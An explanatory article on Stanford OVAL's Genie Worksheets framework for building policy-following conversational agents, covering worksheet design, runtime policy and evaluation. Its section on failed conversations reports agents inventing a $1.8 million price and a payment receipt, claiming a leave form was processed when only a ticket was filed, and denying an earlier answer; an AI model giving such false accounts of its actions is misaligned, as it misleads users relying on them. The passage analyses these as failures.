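# Genie Worksheets: Stanford OVAL's framework for conversational agents that follow a written policy

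## The problem Genie Worksheets was built to solve

Genie Worksheets, from Stanford University's Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL), is a framework for programming conversational agents that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table, enrolling a student in a course or submitting a support ticket. A developer fills in a worksheet, a form-like spreadsheet that specifies what the agent has to find out, under which conditions, and what it should do with the answers. Ordinary program code then applies those rules and chooses what the agent does at each turn of the conversation. The language model has two narrower jobs, which are to turn the user's words into formal updates and to turn the code's instructions into a readable reply (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*).

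Monica Lam, who founded OVAL, developed Genie Worksheets, or Genie for short, with Harshit Joshi, Shicheng Liu, James Chen and Larsen Weigle. Their paper has had three titles. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) first posted it in July 2024 as *LLM-Based Open-Domain Integrated Task and Knowledge Assistants with Programmable Policies*, and in that version the system was called KITA, for "Knowledge Integrated with Tasks Assistant". Version 2 was renamed *Coding Reliable LLM-based Integrated Task and Knowledge Agents with GenieWorksheets*, the title still used in the citation on the project site, Stanford OVAL's *Genie Worksheets*. Version 3 is the paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published in July 2025. Some of the results also changed between versions, so a figure from the 2024 text may not match the published one. OVAL had used the name Genie before. The *Genie*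 of Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019) is a toolkit for training systems that translate voice-assistant commands into code, and in 2021 the lab renamed its voice assistant Almond to Genie, according to *Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond Renamed Genie* (2021).

A task-oriented agent has a job to finish, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. Lam's lecture *The Dialogue State Tracking (DST) Problem*, for a Stanford course on virtual assistants, uses a restaurant booking as the example. The user asks for French food, and the agent recommends Chez TJ in Mountain View. The user asks how far away it is (7.5 miles) and whether there is anything nearer, and the agent finds Left Bank, 2.8 miles away. The user asks to book it. When the agent asks for the day, the user gives the day, the time and the number of guests together. The agent reads the booking back and makes the reservation only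 after the user confirms.

Both sides take the initiative even in this smooth exchange. The agent asks for the details it lacks, while the user interrupts with questions and gives more information than the agent requested. The agent needs rules to decide whether to answer, ask, confirm or book next. These rules are the agent policy, and designs before Genie differ mostly in where they keep it.

### Dialogue trees and the paths they must list

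In a dialogue tree, the policy is a set of branches. The developer writes the agent's question, a fixed set of possible user replies, and the next question for each reply. Joshi and colleagues say that products such as Amazon Lex, Google Dialogflow and Rasa work this way, though they differ in detail. The attraction is control, because the company knows in advance every sentence its agent can say.

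A dialogue tree fails when a user gives a reply it doesn't cover. In Lam's example, the agent asks what kind of restaurant the user wants. One branch handles a name ("Terun on California Ave") and another handles a type of food ("Something that has pizza"), but there is no branch for a user who replies "I don't know, what do you recommend?" Companies often respond by keeping the tree small. When Lam called an airline in October 2023, the automated greeting offered flight status and mileage accounts, and told callers to say "representative" for everything else.

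Joshi and colleagues argue that the number of possible conversation paths grows exponentially, so no developer can write them all. Suppose a booking needs four details: the restaurant, the date, the time and the number of guests. A user can give all four in one turn, spread them over two turns in 14 ways or over three in 36, or give them one at a time in 24 orders. That makes 75 paths if both the grouping and the order count. A fifth detail, such as a phone number, raises the total to 541. These totals assume the user never asks a question, corrects an earlier answer or gives up halfway.

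Developers have long had a way to avoid much of this listing, however. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace it to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system that introduced the frame, a list of slots for the values a task requires (the forerunners of a worksheet's "fields"). The simplest policy for a frame is to ask questions until all the slots are full, query the database and report back. This policy doesn't need the 75 histories, because what to ask next depends only on which slots are still empty. Four slots can be full or empty in just 16 combinations, and one rule, "ask for the first empty slot", covers all of them.

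Commercial systems widely adopted this architecture from around 2010, and Lam's own picture of a commercial dialogue tree includes a step where the agent asks for missing slots. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that developers of dialogue trees program every possible turn. Their objection is stronger for conversations that slot filling can't handle. A user may ask "what do you recommend?", which doesn't give the agent a value to put in a slot. A plain frame also can't make the list of slots depend on the user's answers. In one of their examples, a traveller reports a lost coat, and the agent needs the flight details if the coat was lost on a plane, or the terminal if it was lost at the airport.

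### State machines over intents

Developers can also shrink the tree by classifying utterances by purpose instead of subject. Philosophers of language have long done this, with categories such as requests, promises and warnings, and dialogue researchers adopted the idea, calling the categories "dialogue acts" or "intents". For example, "How far is it?" and "What is my balance?" are both queries, while "Please book it" and "Send the money" both request an action. The developer can then write a state machine, a table of permitted moves, in which each type of user act leads to a type of agent act. Lam and Joshi, in *Evaluation of Task-Oriented Agents*, show one in which a request for an action leads to questions about missing values, then a request for confirmation, then the result. The same machine can serve a restaurant or a bank, because only the values change.

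OVAL had built such a system itself. In *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Campagna, Semnani and colleagues (2020) used a state machine to simulate users and generate training conversations. They compared its output with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people play both the user and the agent. The simulator could produce 85% of the user turns in their validation set. The moves it lacked included switching to another subject partway through, giving booking details before the search was over, and abandoning a booking. It also never generates a turn about two subjects at once, as when a user in one conversation asks for a table for five at Royal Spice on Wednesday at 14:30 and, in the same turn, for a place to stay.

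The finished agent could still reply to that user, because Campagna and colleagues had written it to handle more than the simulator produced and had trained its language component on some hand-labelled conversations as well. The episode is therefore a weaker argument against state machines than it first appears, but it does show how hard they are to build. Campagna and colleagues judged it infeasible to simulate every way in which a user can change course, and Lam, in *Personalized & Social Dialogue Agents*, calls a policy of this type, with 10 user states and 20 dialogue states, "very difficult to write". Joshi and colleagues add that an agent may have to do several things in a single turn, such as report a search result, confirm a date and ask for the number of guests. If every such combination needs its own state, the number of states grows exponentially, which is the dialogue tree's problem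 in a more abstract form.

### Language models with the policy in the prompt

With a large language model, a developer can describe the whole policy in plain language in the prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation, and leave the rest to the model. Lam shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach with an example in which GPT-3 "sells" a plane ticket. The model asks for the date, time and departure airport in a sensible order, without having been trained for the task. Then the user, who wants to fly from San Francisco to New York, asks for the flight number. With no flight database to consult, the model gives a plausible number, AA123, which is an American Airlines flight from Dallas to Honolulu.

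Function calling addresses that gap. The developer describes the available programs, such as one that searches for flights and one that books them, and the model decides when to call each program and with what values. The model can now look up a real flight number, but the policy is still text that it may not follow. Joshi and colleagues argue that models neglect some of their instructions as the number of instructions grows, and that function calling gives the developer very little control over the conversation. In their user study, the GPT-4 Turbo agent with function calling sometimes submitted a form too early or without the confirmation its instructions required. They also tried NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that puts trigger-and-action rules around a language model, and found that it could not keep track of values that a user supplies over several turns.

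The evidence for this criticism comes from GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries, so it is unclear how much applies to newer models. But part of the criticism does not depend on the model's quality. A prompt instruction such as "always confirm before booking" makes confirmation more likely, while the same rule in code runs every time its condition holds. A developer can also inspect, test and change the coded rule without wondering what else in the agent's behaviour will change.

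### The three challenges

Among the older designs, trees keep control but lose flexibility, prompted models do roughly the reverse, and state machines fall somewhere between. Joshi and colleagues wanted a new design to meet three challenges, which OVAL restates for students in Stanford's *CS 224V Assignment 2* (2025).

One goal is to give developers control "without onerous efforts". The assignment illustrates this with a ride-booking agent. In a dialogue tree, the developer writes a procedure that asks for the destination if the user gives a departure city, asks for the time if the user gives the destination, and calls the booking program once it has all three. In a worksheet, the developer declares that the task needs a departure, an arrival and a time, and that the booking program runs when they are filled. The developer no longer has to specify the order of questions and answers. Control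 also includes rules that go beyond filling in a form. For example, a company may want its agent to offer a rental car after a user books a flight, or to warn a passenger at check-in that the plane is late. Joshi and colleagues want developers to be able to write such rules directly, whereas some earlier research trained a neural network on sample conversations and hoped it would learn them.

Users also mix questions with tasks. Sometimes a question interrupts the task, as when a bank's agent asks how much money the user wants to transfer and the user asks how much is in the account. The agent has to answer and then return to the transfer. It is harder when the request itself contains a question. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to book an Italian restaurant in New York for two on Valentine's Day, without naming one. Suppose the user asks for a romantic restaurant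 instead. The agent can enter the date directly in the booking, but "romantic" is not a restaurant's name, and it is probably not a column in any database either. The agent has to search for restaurants that fit, probably using their reviews, and then enter the user's choice in the booking.

A slot-filling system that expects a name at this point has no slot for the word, while a system that only answers questions would find the restaurants but lose track of the booking. Lam's *An Introduction to Agents* gives an example from course enrolment in which slot filling and question answering are even more closely connected. A student wants to satisfy a particular degree requirement with a course taken for four units. "Four units" is both a value for the enrolment form and a condition on the search, since a course that allows at most three units would be no use.

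The remaining challenge is memory. Joshi and colleagues observe that language models lose track of relevant details in long conversations, then ask for them again or make them up. In another of Lam's examples, a student starts by saying that the course should be for three units. The student then looks through several lists of suggestions, asks about 15 more courses, and chooses an algorithms course without mentioning units again. The agent should enrol the student for three units. A model that works from the transcript has to find that number in a long conversation where the user may have changed other answers. Genie stores it in a field of the partly filled worksheet, so the form the developer wrote to specify the task also serves as the agent's memory of the conversation.

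## How a developer writes a worksheet

A developer starts by listing what users may want done. Joshi and colleagues use a university support agent as their example. According to Stanford's course assignment, it covers three tasks from seven pages of Stanford's ticket portal. A student may have trouble enrolling in a class, have a problem with a leave of absence, or find that credit for an outside exam is missing. Besides the worksheets for these tasks, the developer supplies a Python file with the functions that carry them out (here, submitting a ticket), the settings for any knowledge source, and some worked examples for the language model.

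The developer next splits the tasks into worksheets. A top-level worksheet, Main, is open from the start, and the agent uses it to find out what the student wants. A task with its own questions gets another worksheet, which opens only when the student needs it. The ticket agent has seven task worksheets in all. Each extra worksheet lengthens the parser's prompt, which includes all of them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that an agent with more than 20 worksheets may need an extra step to pick out the relevant ones first.

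### The rows of the ticket worksheet

Each worksheet takes one row of the spreadsheet, and its fields take the rows below it. Here is part of the ticket agent in shortened form, without one longer predicate that comes up later:

| Worksheet | Predicate | Type | Name | Description | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | | Task | | | `say(submit_ticket(self.student_task, ...))` |
| | | Enum | student_task | The type of student request | |
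| | `self.student_task == "TroubleShoot"` | TroubleShoot | trouble_shoot | The student's enrollment issues | |
| | | str | extra_details | Any other detail to add | |
| | | confirm | confirm | Whether to submit the ticket | `if self.confirm == False: say("Thank you, how else can I help you?"); exitws()` |
| TroubleShoot | `self.student_task == "TroubleShoot"` | Task | | | |
| services_general_info | | KB | | | |

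"Enum" means a choice from a fixed list. For `student_task`, the developer enters the options TroubleShoot, Leave of Absence and Test Credits in a separate column. The field has no predicate, so the student can give its value at any point in the conversation.

Suppose a student writes that she can't join the waitlist for a course. The parser should set `student_task` to TroubleShoot, which makes the predicate on `trouble_shoot` true. That field's type is the TroubleShoot worksheet, so the agent can fill it only by completing the worksheet, and it starts asking the worksheet's questions. A student with missing exam credit is never asked those questions. Once the required fields have values and the student has confirmed the ticket, the action in Main's row calls `submit_ticket` and reports the result.

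The agent asks its questions in the order of the rows, but the student can answer several at once or start with the last.

### Settings for each field

Each field has a kind, which determines where its value comes from. The user supplies the value of an input field, such as `student_task`. Only the agent is meant to set an internal field, and an output field gets its value from a function call or a database query. The runtime's published source code, Genie Worksheets' *Environment*, protects internal fields by leaving them out of the outline that the parser receives. A programmer's note in the code lists blocking user-supplied values for these fields as still to be done.

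The developer also decides how hard the agent should try to get a value. If the Required cell is TRUE, the agent asks and does not proceed without an answer. If it is FALSE, the agent still asks, but the user may decline. If Don't Ask is TRUE, the agent never asks for the value but records it if the user offers it. Joshi and colleagues suggest this setting for seating preferences at a restaurant, and Stanford's example is "Is the user annoyed?" Don't Ask overrides Required because the code makes every Don't Ask field optional.

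A developer can require confirmation of a single field or of the whole worksheet. If a field's Confirmation cell is TRUE, the agent checks that value with the user, which is worth the extra turn when a mistake would be serious. If the worksheet has a field of type `confirm`, the agent must get the user's agreement to all the values before the worksheet's action runs. The code accepts a "yes" only if the agent has just asked for it, and cancels the confirmation if the user then changes another field. The developer should mark the `confirm` field as Required, because the code counts a worksheet as complete when only optional fields are empty.

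According to a to-do note in Genie Worksheets' *Quickstart Guide*, Genie uses types only to guide the parser, and developers should "think of them as type hints". The published code is consistent with the note, since the function that stores a value never compares it with the declared type. Joshi and colleagues, however, write that the type definition controls the value a field can store, and they list type checking among the runtime's functions. A developer who needs a field to contain an actual number or date should therefore check the value in Python.

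The program that loads the spreadsheet, *From Spreadsheet* in Genie Worksheets' source code, stops with an error at any type name it doesn't recognise. For example, it accepts `str` and `bool`, but not the `string` and `boolean` in a sample outline in Genie Worksheets' *Course Enrollment Assistant*. It also requires the labels `worksheet` and `db` where the paper uses Task and KB.

The same loader reads a validation column that the paper doesn't mention, where the developer can write a rule in plain language. A language model then judges whether each new value satisfies the rule. A limit on party size would have helped the restaurant agent in the user study, where one participant asked for a table for 87,236 people. The agent read the number back, the participant confirmed it, and the agent said the booking was made. Type checking would not have caught this, since 87,236 is a valid whole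 number. A limit that must be strictly enforced belongs in ordinary code, either in an action or in the function that makes the booking.

### Predicates and actions

A predicate is a line of Python, so it runs exactly as the developer wrote it, even if it contains a mistake. The ticket worksheet appears to contain one. A later field in Main waits until `student_task` has a value and `self.trouble_shoot and self.leave_of_abs and self.test_credits` is true. Read as ordinary Python, this requires all three subtasks, although the student has chosen only one. The three were presumably meant to be joined by "or". Python is also case-sensitive, so it treats "Troubleshoot", the spelling Joshi and colleagues use for the option in their running text, as different from "TroubleShoot".

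Actions are also written in Python, and their position in the sheet determines when they run. A field action runs when the field gets a value, or after the user confirms the value if the developer has asked for confirmation. It suits a rule about a single answer. A worksheet action runs once the form is complete, so a call that needs several values belongs there. In the restaurant example from Genie Worksheets, the worksheet action passes the restaurant, date, time, number of people and special instructions to the function `book_restaurant`.

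Actions can use three built-in commands to steer the conversation:

- `say` gives the user a message that the developer has written or that another function returns.
- `propose` opens another worksheet with some values already in place. A flight-booking worksheet could end by proposing a hotel booking at the flight's destination.
- `exitws` marks the current worksheet as abandoned and closes it.

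The ticket agent needs `exitws` for a student who decides not to submit. Answering "no" sets `confirm` to False, and the field's action then thanks the student and closes the worksheet with `exitws`. If the worksheet stayed open, the refusal could count as completing it, because the code checks only that `confirm` has a value, which can be False. But Stanford's version of the row omits `exitws`, and the part of the published code that handles built-in commands includes `say` and `propose` but not `exitws`. A developer should test a refusal before letting the agent call a function that spends money.

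### Knowledge sources

A knowledge worksheet describes what the agent can look up. For a database, the developer lists the columns as internal fields, since users can't change the data. The developer also marks one column as the primary key, which identifies each record. The ticket agent's `services_general_info` needs less detail because it stands for a set of free-text documents. The agent searches these through a vector database, which finds passages similar in meaning to the query.

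To query databases, Genie uses SUQL, OVAL's extension of SQL that can also query free text. SUQL adds a function called `answer`, which has a language model answer a question about a piece of text, such as a restaurant's reviews. An otherwise standard SQL query in the appendix of Joshi and colleagues' paper searches for programming courses by keeping the rows where `answer(description, 'is this a programming course?') = 'Yes'`.

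A knowledge worksheet can also be the type of a field in a task worksheet. Joshi and colleagues give the example `restaurant: Restaurant`, which means the `restaurant` field of a booking should hold a record from the restaurant database. In the romantic restaurant example, the record the user picks from the search results goes straight into this field. For this to work, the developer has to declare what type of object a search returns and give it a primary key. Otherwise the code leaves the result as a plain row of data.

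The developer also has to load the data into PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and may add functions that limit the number of results or drop columns the user doesn't need. The developer then chooses between two parsers for turning questions into queries. According to Genie Worksheets, the simple one is faster, while the "ReAct" one, which works in several steps, is more accurate. For their course-enrollment agent, Joshi and colleagues built a multi-step parser that can inspect the tables and try out queries, because the original SUQL parser often failed when there were several tables.

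### Functions and example parses

The developer can call a function such as `submit_ticket` from an action, as in the table above, or put the function's name in the worksheet's own row. With the second method, the code passes every field to the function by name, so the function's parameters must have the same names as the fields. Functions can do more than submit forms. For example, the course agent has one that checks whether a course is full.

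The developer also has to write example parses by hand, to show the parser how to turn a user's words into updates. According to Genie Worksheets' *Creating Prompts*, each example includes the current state of the worksheets, the agent's last acts, the last exchange with the user, and the code that the parser should produce. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the worksheet contains the course CS 224C and a letter grade. The agent has asked for the number of units, and the student replies, "I would take 3 units". The correct output is a single line that sets the units field to 3. The response generator also needs examples, such as one showing how to report a search that found nothing.

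Developers also need to give the parser examples, which is easy to miss. The documentation's home page, Genie Worksheets, advertises a format that spares developers from managing prompts, and Lam and Joshi tell students that the developer only needs to supply the worksheet. A few examples may be enough, since the parser needed only three in OVAL's benchmark tests. But Joshi and colleagues expect the choice of examples to affect performance, and they suggest collecting a larger set so the system could select examples that suit each user's message.

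Field names and descriptions also affect the parser. Genie presents each worksheet to the language model as a Python function with the fields as its parameters, so a name like `departure_city` is more helpful than `x1`. According to Stanford's assignment, performance "depends heavily" on these labels. Names may matter more than descriptions, because the code that prepares the function signature includes only each field's name and type, and the model receives the description when the agent asks for the field. Renaming a field can therefore change how the agent interprets users' messages, even if the rules stay the same.

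### Size and completeness

Joshi and colleagues give the sizes of the three agents in their user study, and of a banking agent that they built for a benchmark:

| Agent | Task worksheets | Knowledge worksheets | Fields | Predicates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reservation | 2 | 2 | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| Course enrollment | 4 | 4 | 52 | 3 | 1 |
| Ticket submission | 7 | 1 | 29 | 18 | 2 |
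| Banking (benchmark) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The number of fields is a poor measure of how complicated the policy is. The course agent has the most fields, but many of them only describe its databases. In the version that Lam and Joshi show to students, 33 fields are database columns and nine belong to the enrollment form. The ticket agent has fewer fields but six times as many predicates, each of which is a rule that the developer has to write correctly.

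Joshi and colleagues report that the banking agent's policy takes nine lines in a worksheet and 31 in AnyTOD, an earlier system that also lets developers program the policy. The comparison suggests that worksheets are compact, but the nine lines can't be the whole specification, because the agent has ten fields and each has its own row. The count presumably covers only the rules, and it leaves out the example parses and the Python functions.

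Even a correct worksheet may not cover everything users want. In one conversation from the user study, a participant who had just submitted a ticket about exam credits asked where to apply for a leave of absence. The agent offered help with checking a form's status, discontinuing a leave or enrollment, or returning early. None of these fit. "I just need to know how to do it," the participant replied, and the agent reported that it had processed a request with that sentence as the description of the issue. It then explained how to enroll in classes, and later reported processing a leave form. The worksheet seems to have had no option for a student who wanted to apply for leave. The parser was also partly at fault, since it should have sent the question to the agent's documents. These apparently contained the answer, because the GPT-4 Turbo agent with function calling gave another participant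 the full procedure.

OVAL treats writing a complete worksheet as an open research problem. In its 2025 course, Lam and Joshi proposed two student projects on "the difficulty in creating a complete Genie Worksheet". One would simulate conversations to find out what an agent can't yet do, using an investment agent for Fidelity's funds as the test case. The other would derive a complete worksheet from real conversations, so the developer would no longer have to anticipate every request.

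## How Genie handles a turn, and where its control ends

Joshi and colleagues illustrate a turn with a student enrolling in courses. The student has asked for courses where students are happy with the workload, and the agent has listed some and asked which one to take. The student replies, "I will take the HCI course" (human-computer interaction), and asks whether it can count for more than three units. This message contains both a value for the form and a question for the database.

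### From the student's message to the reply

The parser, a call to a language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the user study), handles the message first. It doesn't receive the whole conversation. Besides the worksheets and the developer's example parses, it gets the dialogue state, the agent's last acts, the agent's last message and the student's reply. From these it writes Python statements that update the state. In simplified form, the updates for this turn would be:

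```
course_1.course_id = "HCI347"
answer("What is the maximum number of units for HCI 347?")
```

The first line fills in a field. The second keeps the question in plain English but rewords it to make sense on its own, without "it" or "the HCI course". If the student later settled on four units, the parser would write `course_1.units = 4`, and a request to take CS 229 as well would create a new `Course` worksheet. Under its prompt, the parser should leave a field empty if the user hasn't given a value, and should not copy values from an existing worksheet into a new one.

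A second parser, also based on a language model, turns the question into a SUQL query. The course database has a column for maximum units, so the query could be as simple as `SELECT max_units FROM courses WHERE 'HCI 347' = ANY(course_codes)`. Because this parser is separate, a developer can improve the database search without changing the part that fills in forms.

The runtime, which is ordinary code, then applies the updates and runs the query. It adds a REPORT act for the result, five units. The form's field for the number of units is still empty, so the runtime also adds an ASK act for that field. The response generator, another model call, receives the two acts, the updated state and the last exchange. It generates a reply telling the student that the course "can be up to 5 units" and asking, "Would you like to take it?"

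That question differs slightly from the runtime's instruction, even in the paper's own example. The ASK act was for the number of units, and the student had already picked the course. The difference does no harm here, because if the student just says "yes", the units field stays empty and the runtime will ask for it again on the next turn.

Genie's dialogue state keeps every task worksheet but only the knowledge queries from the latest turn, so that it doesn't grow too large. According to Stanford's *Understanding Dialogue State in Genie*, the record of a query includes the databases searched, the question, the formal query and the result. After 15 more questions, Genie will still have the student's enrollment details, but not the list of courses from an earlier search.

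### The policy algorithm and the five agent acts

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Coding Reliable LLM-based Integrated Task and Knowledge Agents with GenieWorksheets*, set out the agent policy as an algorithm. The runtime compares the dialogue state before and after the parse, then goes through four steps:

1. If the parse contains a new knowledge query, run it and report the result. If the query lacks a required value, ask for that value instead.
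2. For each field that the parse has filled or changed, ask the user to confirm the value if the developer requires it. Otherwise, run the field's action.
3. Run the actions of every worksheet that is complete and whose actions haven't run yet.
4. Find the first required field that is still empty, ask for it, and stop.

The last step of the pseudocode mentions only required fields, but according to the paper's description of the field settings, the agent also asks for optional ones.

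The HCI turn uses the first and last steps. Stanford's *Understanding Agent Policy in Genie Framework* illustrates the other branch of the first step with a user who wants to book a romantic restaurant in London. The search needs a date and a time, so the agent asks for both before searching.

Because of the order of the steps, the agent answers the user's questions before asking its own. Steps 1 and 2 cover only what has just changed, but steps 3 and 4 cover all the open worksheets. After an interruption, the agent therefore returns to any question whose field is still empty. Lam and Joshi ask their students whether a stack, in which the program always returns to the newest unfinished item first, would work instead. A stack would suit a user who asks one question and then goes back to the form, but users can also switch between several tasks or change an old answer. Genie's runtime avoids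 this problem by scanning the worksheets again on every turn.

The algorithm's output is a list of agent acts, of which there are five types:

| Act | Instruction to the response generator | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| REPORT | Give the result of a query or a completed task | "I found two French restaurants." |
| CONFIRM | Check a value with the user | "You want the table for 7 pm, is that right?" |
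| SAY | Give a particular message | "Thank you, how else can I help you?" |
| PROPOSE | Suggest a new task or query, perhaps with some values already filled in | "Shall I book a hotel in Chicago too?" |
| ASK | Ask for the value of a field | "How many people are coming?" |

One turn can produce several acts, such as a report, a confirmation and a question, and the response generator combines them into a single reply.

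The developer writes the message for a SAY act, which seems to give them more control than any other act does. But the response generator's prompt, as Joshi and colleagues print it, doesn't list SAY among the possible acts. A developer who needs exact wording, for a legal notice for example, should check that the message reaches the user unchanged.

### What the code decides and what the models decide

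The algorithm always chooses the same acts when given the same parse, worksheets and results from databases and functions. The main exception is a field's optional validation rule, which a language model applies.

The same acts can produce different replies because Joshi and colleagues set the response generator's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.7. They set the parser's to 0. These settings don't support their claim that the acts cause the model to generate "a deterministic response". They also acknowledge in their limitations that results can vary from run to run.

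Genie relies on a prompt to keep the reply close to the acts. Under this prompt, the response generator must perform every act on the list and never answer "Give me a moment". Genie therefore still depends on a model following written instructions, the weakness it was designed to avoid, although a short list of acts for one turn is much easier to follow than a whole policy. Joshi and colleagues describe no component that checks the finished reply against the acts. If the list is empty, the response generator replies to the user directly under Stanford's guidelines, with no act to constrain it.

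The parse is the other weak point, because the runtime can't distinguish a value the user supplied from one the parser made up. In a conversation that Joshi and colleagues present as a good example, a student asked to take CS147 for five units and didn't mention a grade type. The agent's summary still listed a letter grade, which the student had chosen only for another course. The parser had probably copied the value, against its instructions. Because the field was already filled, the runtime didn't ask the student for a grade type.

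### Where the failed conversations went wrong

Joshi and colleagues also publish a bad conversation for each of their three Genie agents. The transcripts contain the messages but not the parses or acts behind them, so readers have to partly infer where a fault occurred.

The restaurant agent's bad conversation included a booking for 87,236 people. The parser and the runtime both worked correctly, so the fault was in the worksheet, which had no effective limit on party size.

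The participant then kept asking what the booking would cost. The agent said it needed to check and asked for "a moment", a reply that the prompt forbids. The participant claimed to have heard that the price was around $1.8 million and offered to transfer it, and the agent agreed that this was the expected cost. When the participant wrote "ok i sent it", the agent replied, "We have received your payment of $1.8M".

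No payment had taken place, and the booking function doesn't take payments, so the response generator almost certainly made up both the agreement on price and the receipt. The parser may have contributed. If it had turned the question about cost into a query, the runtime should have reported a result, even an empty one. It seems more likely that the parser wrote no query, which left the response generator with no acts to base its reply on. A developer could prevent this in code by sending a fixed message whenever there are no acts, but the agent would then be worse at small talk.

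In the ticket agent's bad conversation, about a leave of absence, the agent filed a request when the participant only wanted information. The worksheet and the parser were probably both at fault, but a confirmation should still have stopped the request. Joshi and colleagues write that their agents explicitly confirm every action with side effects before running it. The agent had done so for the participant's first ticket, about missing exam credits, by listing all the details and waiting for a "yes".

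It filed the leave request without any such check and without asking for the participant's name again. Most likely, the parser updated the first ticket instead of opening a new one, so the old confirmation and name carried over. The published code should prevent this, because it cancels a confirmation when another field changes, but the study took place in June 2024 and may have used an earlier version.

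The participant tried again, explaining that their mother was sick. The agent asked how and when they had submitted the leave form, a question for students who have already applied. The participant answered "In person" and "yesterday", and the agent said the form "has been processed successfully". Genie could only have submitted a support ticket. The parser had probably chosen the wrong task, and the response generator then described the ticket as if it were the leave. A student who believed the message might stop attending classes.

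The course agent's bad conversation contains a message similar to the one about HCI. The student wrote "I will take CS131" and asked for a summary of the course. The agent gave the summary but seems not to have recorded the choice, since it later entered a different course as the first one and the student had to choose CS131 again. The parser presumably wrote the query but left out the update to the form.

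The same conversation shows a drawback of discarding old searches. The agent had listed CS 432 among some computer vision courses. When the student asked four messages later how it differed from CS131, the agent denied having listed it and offered details of "other courses that were mentioned", none of which had come up before. If Genie worked as the paper describes, the earlier list was no longer in the state by then, so the response generator could not check its denial against the list.

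The agent handled the form much better. When it asked for the grade type and units for CS131, the student said both were the same as for the other course, and the agent filled in a letter grade and three units. The student then changed the grade type for the other course only. The agent updated it, left CS131 unchanged and asked for confirmation again.

### What is left of the claim about hallucination

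In their 2025 lecture, Lam and Joshi describe Genie as the only technique based on language models "that does not hallucinate on Query results/Actions". They also call it "deployable with additional engineering" and mention pilots with companies. Stanford promises "No made-up information" in its documentation.

From the user's point of view, the restaurant conversation contradicts both halves of the lecture's claim, because the agent invented a query result (the price) and an action (the payment). The system may have improved between the study and the lecture, but the lecture uses that study's completion rates as evidence.

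The runtime code does, however, run an action only when the conditions in the worksheet hold, and it records a result only when a query or function has returned one. Even in the restaurant conversation, there is no sign that Genie's records contained a payment. These checks are an advantage over an agent in which the language model decides when to call a function, because that model can misread an instruction and make the call directly.

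But a record can be accurate even when the agent ran the wrong query. When the student in the bad course conversation asked which courses had more graduate students than undergraduates, the agent searched for courses worth at least 100 units, "as a possible indicator of graduate-level courses", and correctly reported that it had found none. For questions about free text, the result also depends on how the model behind SUQL's `answer` function interprets the text.

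A company using Genie should therefore treat the dialogue state and function logs, not the chat, as the record of what happened. For important actions, such as a payment or a leave of absence, it would be safer to show the user a receipt generated by code from that record.

### How users can correct mistakes

Joshi and colleagues rely on the user to catch the parser's mistakes, so the agent says how it interpreted a question when it answers, and asks for confirmation before taking an action with side effects.

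In their example of the first safeguard, a student asks for highly rated AI courses in the spring. The parser interprets "highly rated" as a rating above 4.4. The agent states this threshold in its reply, so the student can ask for courses rated above 4.0 instead. The parser then changes the condition in the query. Joshi and colleagues argue that Genie shouldn't discard wrong entries too soon, because they help the parser work out what the user is correcting.

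When the agent searched for courses worth 100 units, saying only "I found nothing" would have misled the student, but the restated query made it obvious that the agent had misunderstood. In another of the paper's examples, a student who wanted a computer science class learned that the agent had searched for one worth between 45 and 60 units, a condition left over from an earlier question about a master's degree. The student replied that they just wanted the names of three classes.

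Joshi and colleagues also count as an error a case in which the agent was arguably right. A user booking a table mentioned "our anniversary", and the agent asked how many people were coming. The user answered, a little impatiently, that it would be just the two of them. But the parser is instructed not to assume any value, and some couples celebrate with their families, so asking was better than guessing.

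Confirmation works only if the agent shows the user what they are confirming, and the response generator sometimes leaves out those details. In one example, the agent asked a student to confirm "all the fields" without listing any, and the student replied, "what details". The student in the bad course conversation had to ask the same thing. In the good course conversation, the agent's final confirmation request also listed no details, but the student said yes anyway.

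Users can miss errors even when the agent lists the values. The student in the good conversation had asked about CS 448, a computer graphics topics course, but the agent looked up CS 448B, a data visualization course, and later included it in the summary. The student confirmed the summary, which also listed a letter grade for CS147 that they had never requested. Both errors were harder to spot than a rating of 4.4. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a developer might have code compare the final values with the user's earlier choices, or have the agent ask about an important field separately.

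### Cost and speed

Genie makes at least two model calls per turn, one for the parser and one for the response generator. It makes more when a user's question needs a knowledge query. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that these intermediate calls make Genie slower and more expensive to run.

Genie's developers consider the extra cost and delay necessary for a reliable agent. A turn that only fills in a field needs no database search, so the delay is probably longest when the user asks a question. The simpler query parser can shorten that delay, but a wrong query adds at least one more turn for the user.

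## What the benchmark and the user study show

The published transcripts show how Genie can fail but don't measure how often it does. Joshi and colleagues measured its reliability on StarV2, a public benchmark of recorded conversations, and in a study with 62 people. Genie did far better than a prompted language model in both. The user study is the more realistic test, but each group had only about ten people, and the agent Genie was compared with ran on a model from April 2024.

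### Choosing the next action in StarV2

In StarV2's conversations, one person plays the customer and another, the "wizard", plays the agent by following a written policy. At each agent turn, the system under test chooses the next action from a fixed list. For trip planning, the list includes asking for the departure location, looking up directions and giving the final direction. A choice is correct if it matches what the wizard did.

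The score, System Action F1, combines precision and recall for each action. Suppose a system asks for the user's PIN ten times, and the wizard asked for it on eight of those occasions and on eight others. The system's precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/16, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.62. The benchmark averages the F1 scores over all actions, giving common ones more weight, and multiplies by 100.

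Joshi and colleagues used the three domains with the most complex logic. In the bank domain, for example, the agent asks a customer reporting fraud for a name, an account number and a PIN. A customer who can't supply these has to give a date of birth and answer two security questions instead. AnyTOD held the previous record. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on about 6,000 examples from the other domains, while Genie's parser used three examples.

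| System | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTOD, extra training, no coded policy | 53.1 | 51.5 | 81.1 |
| AnyTOD, extra training, coded policy | 65.0 | 62.9 | 86.3 |
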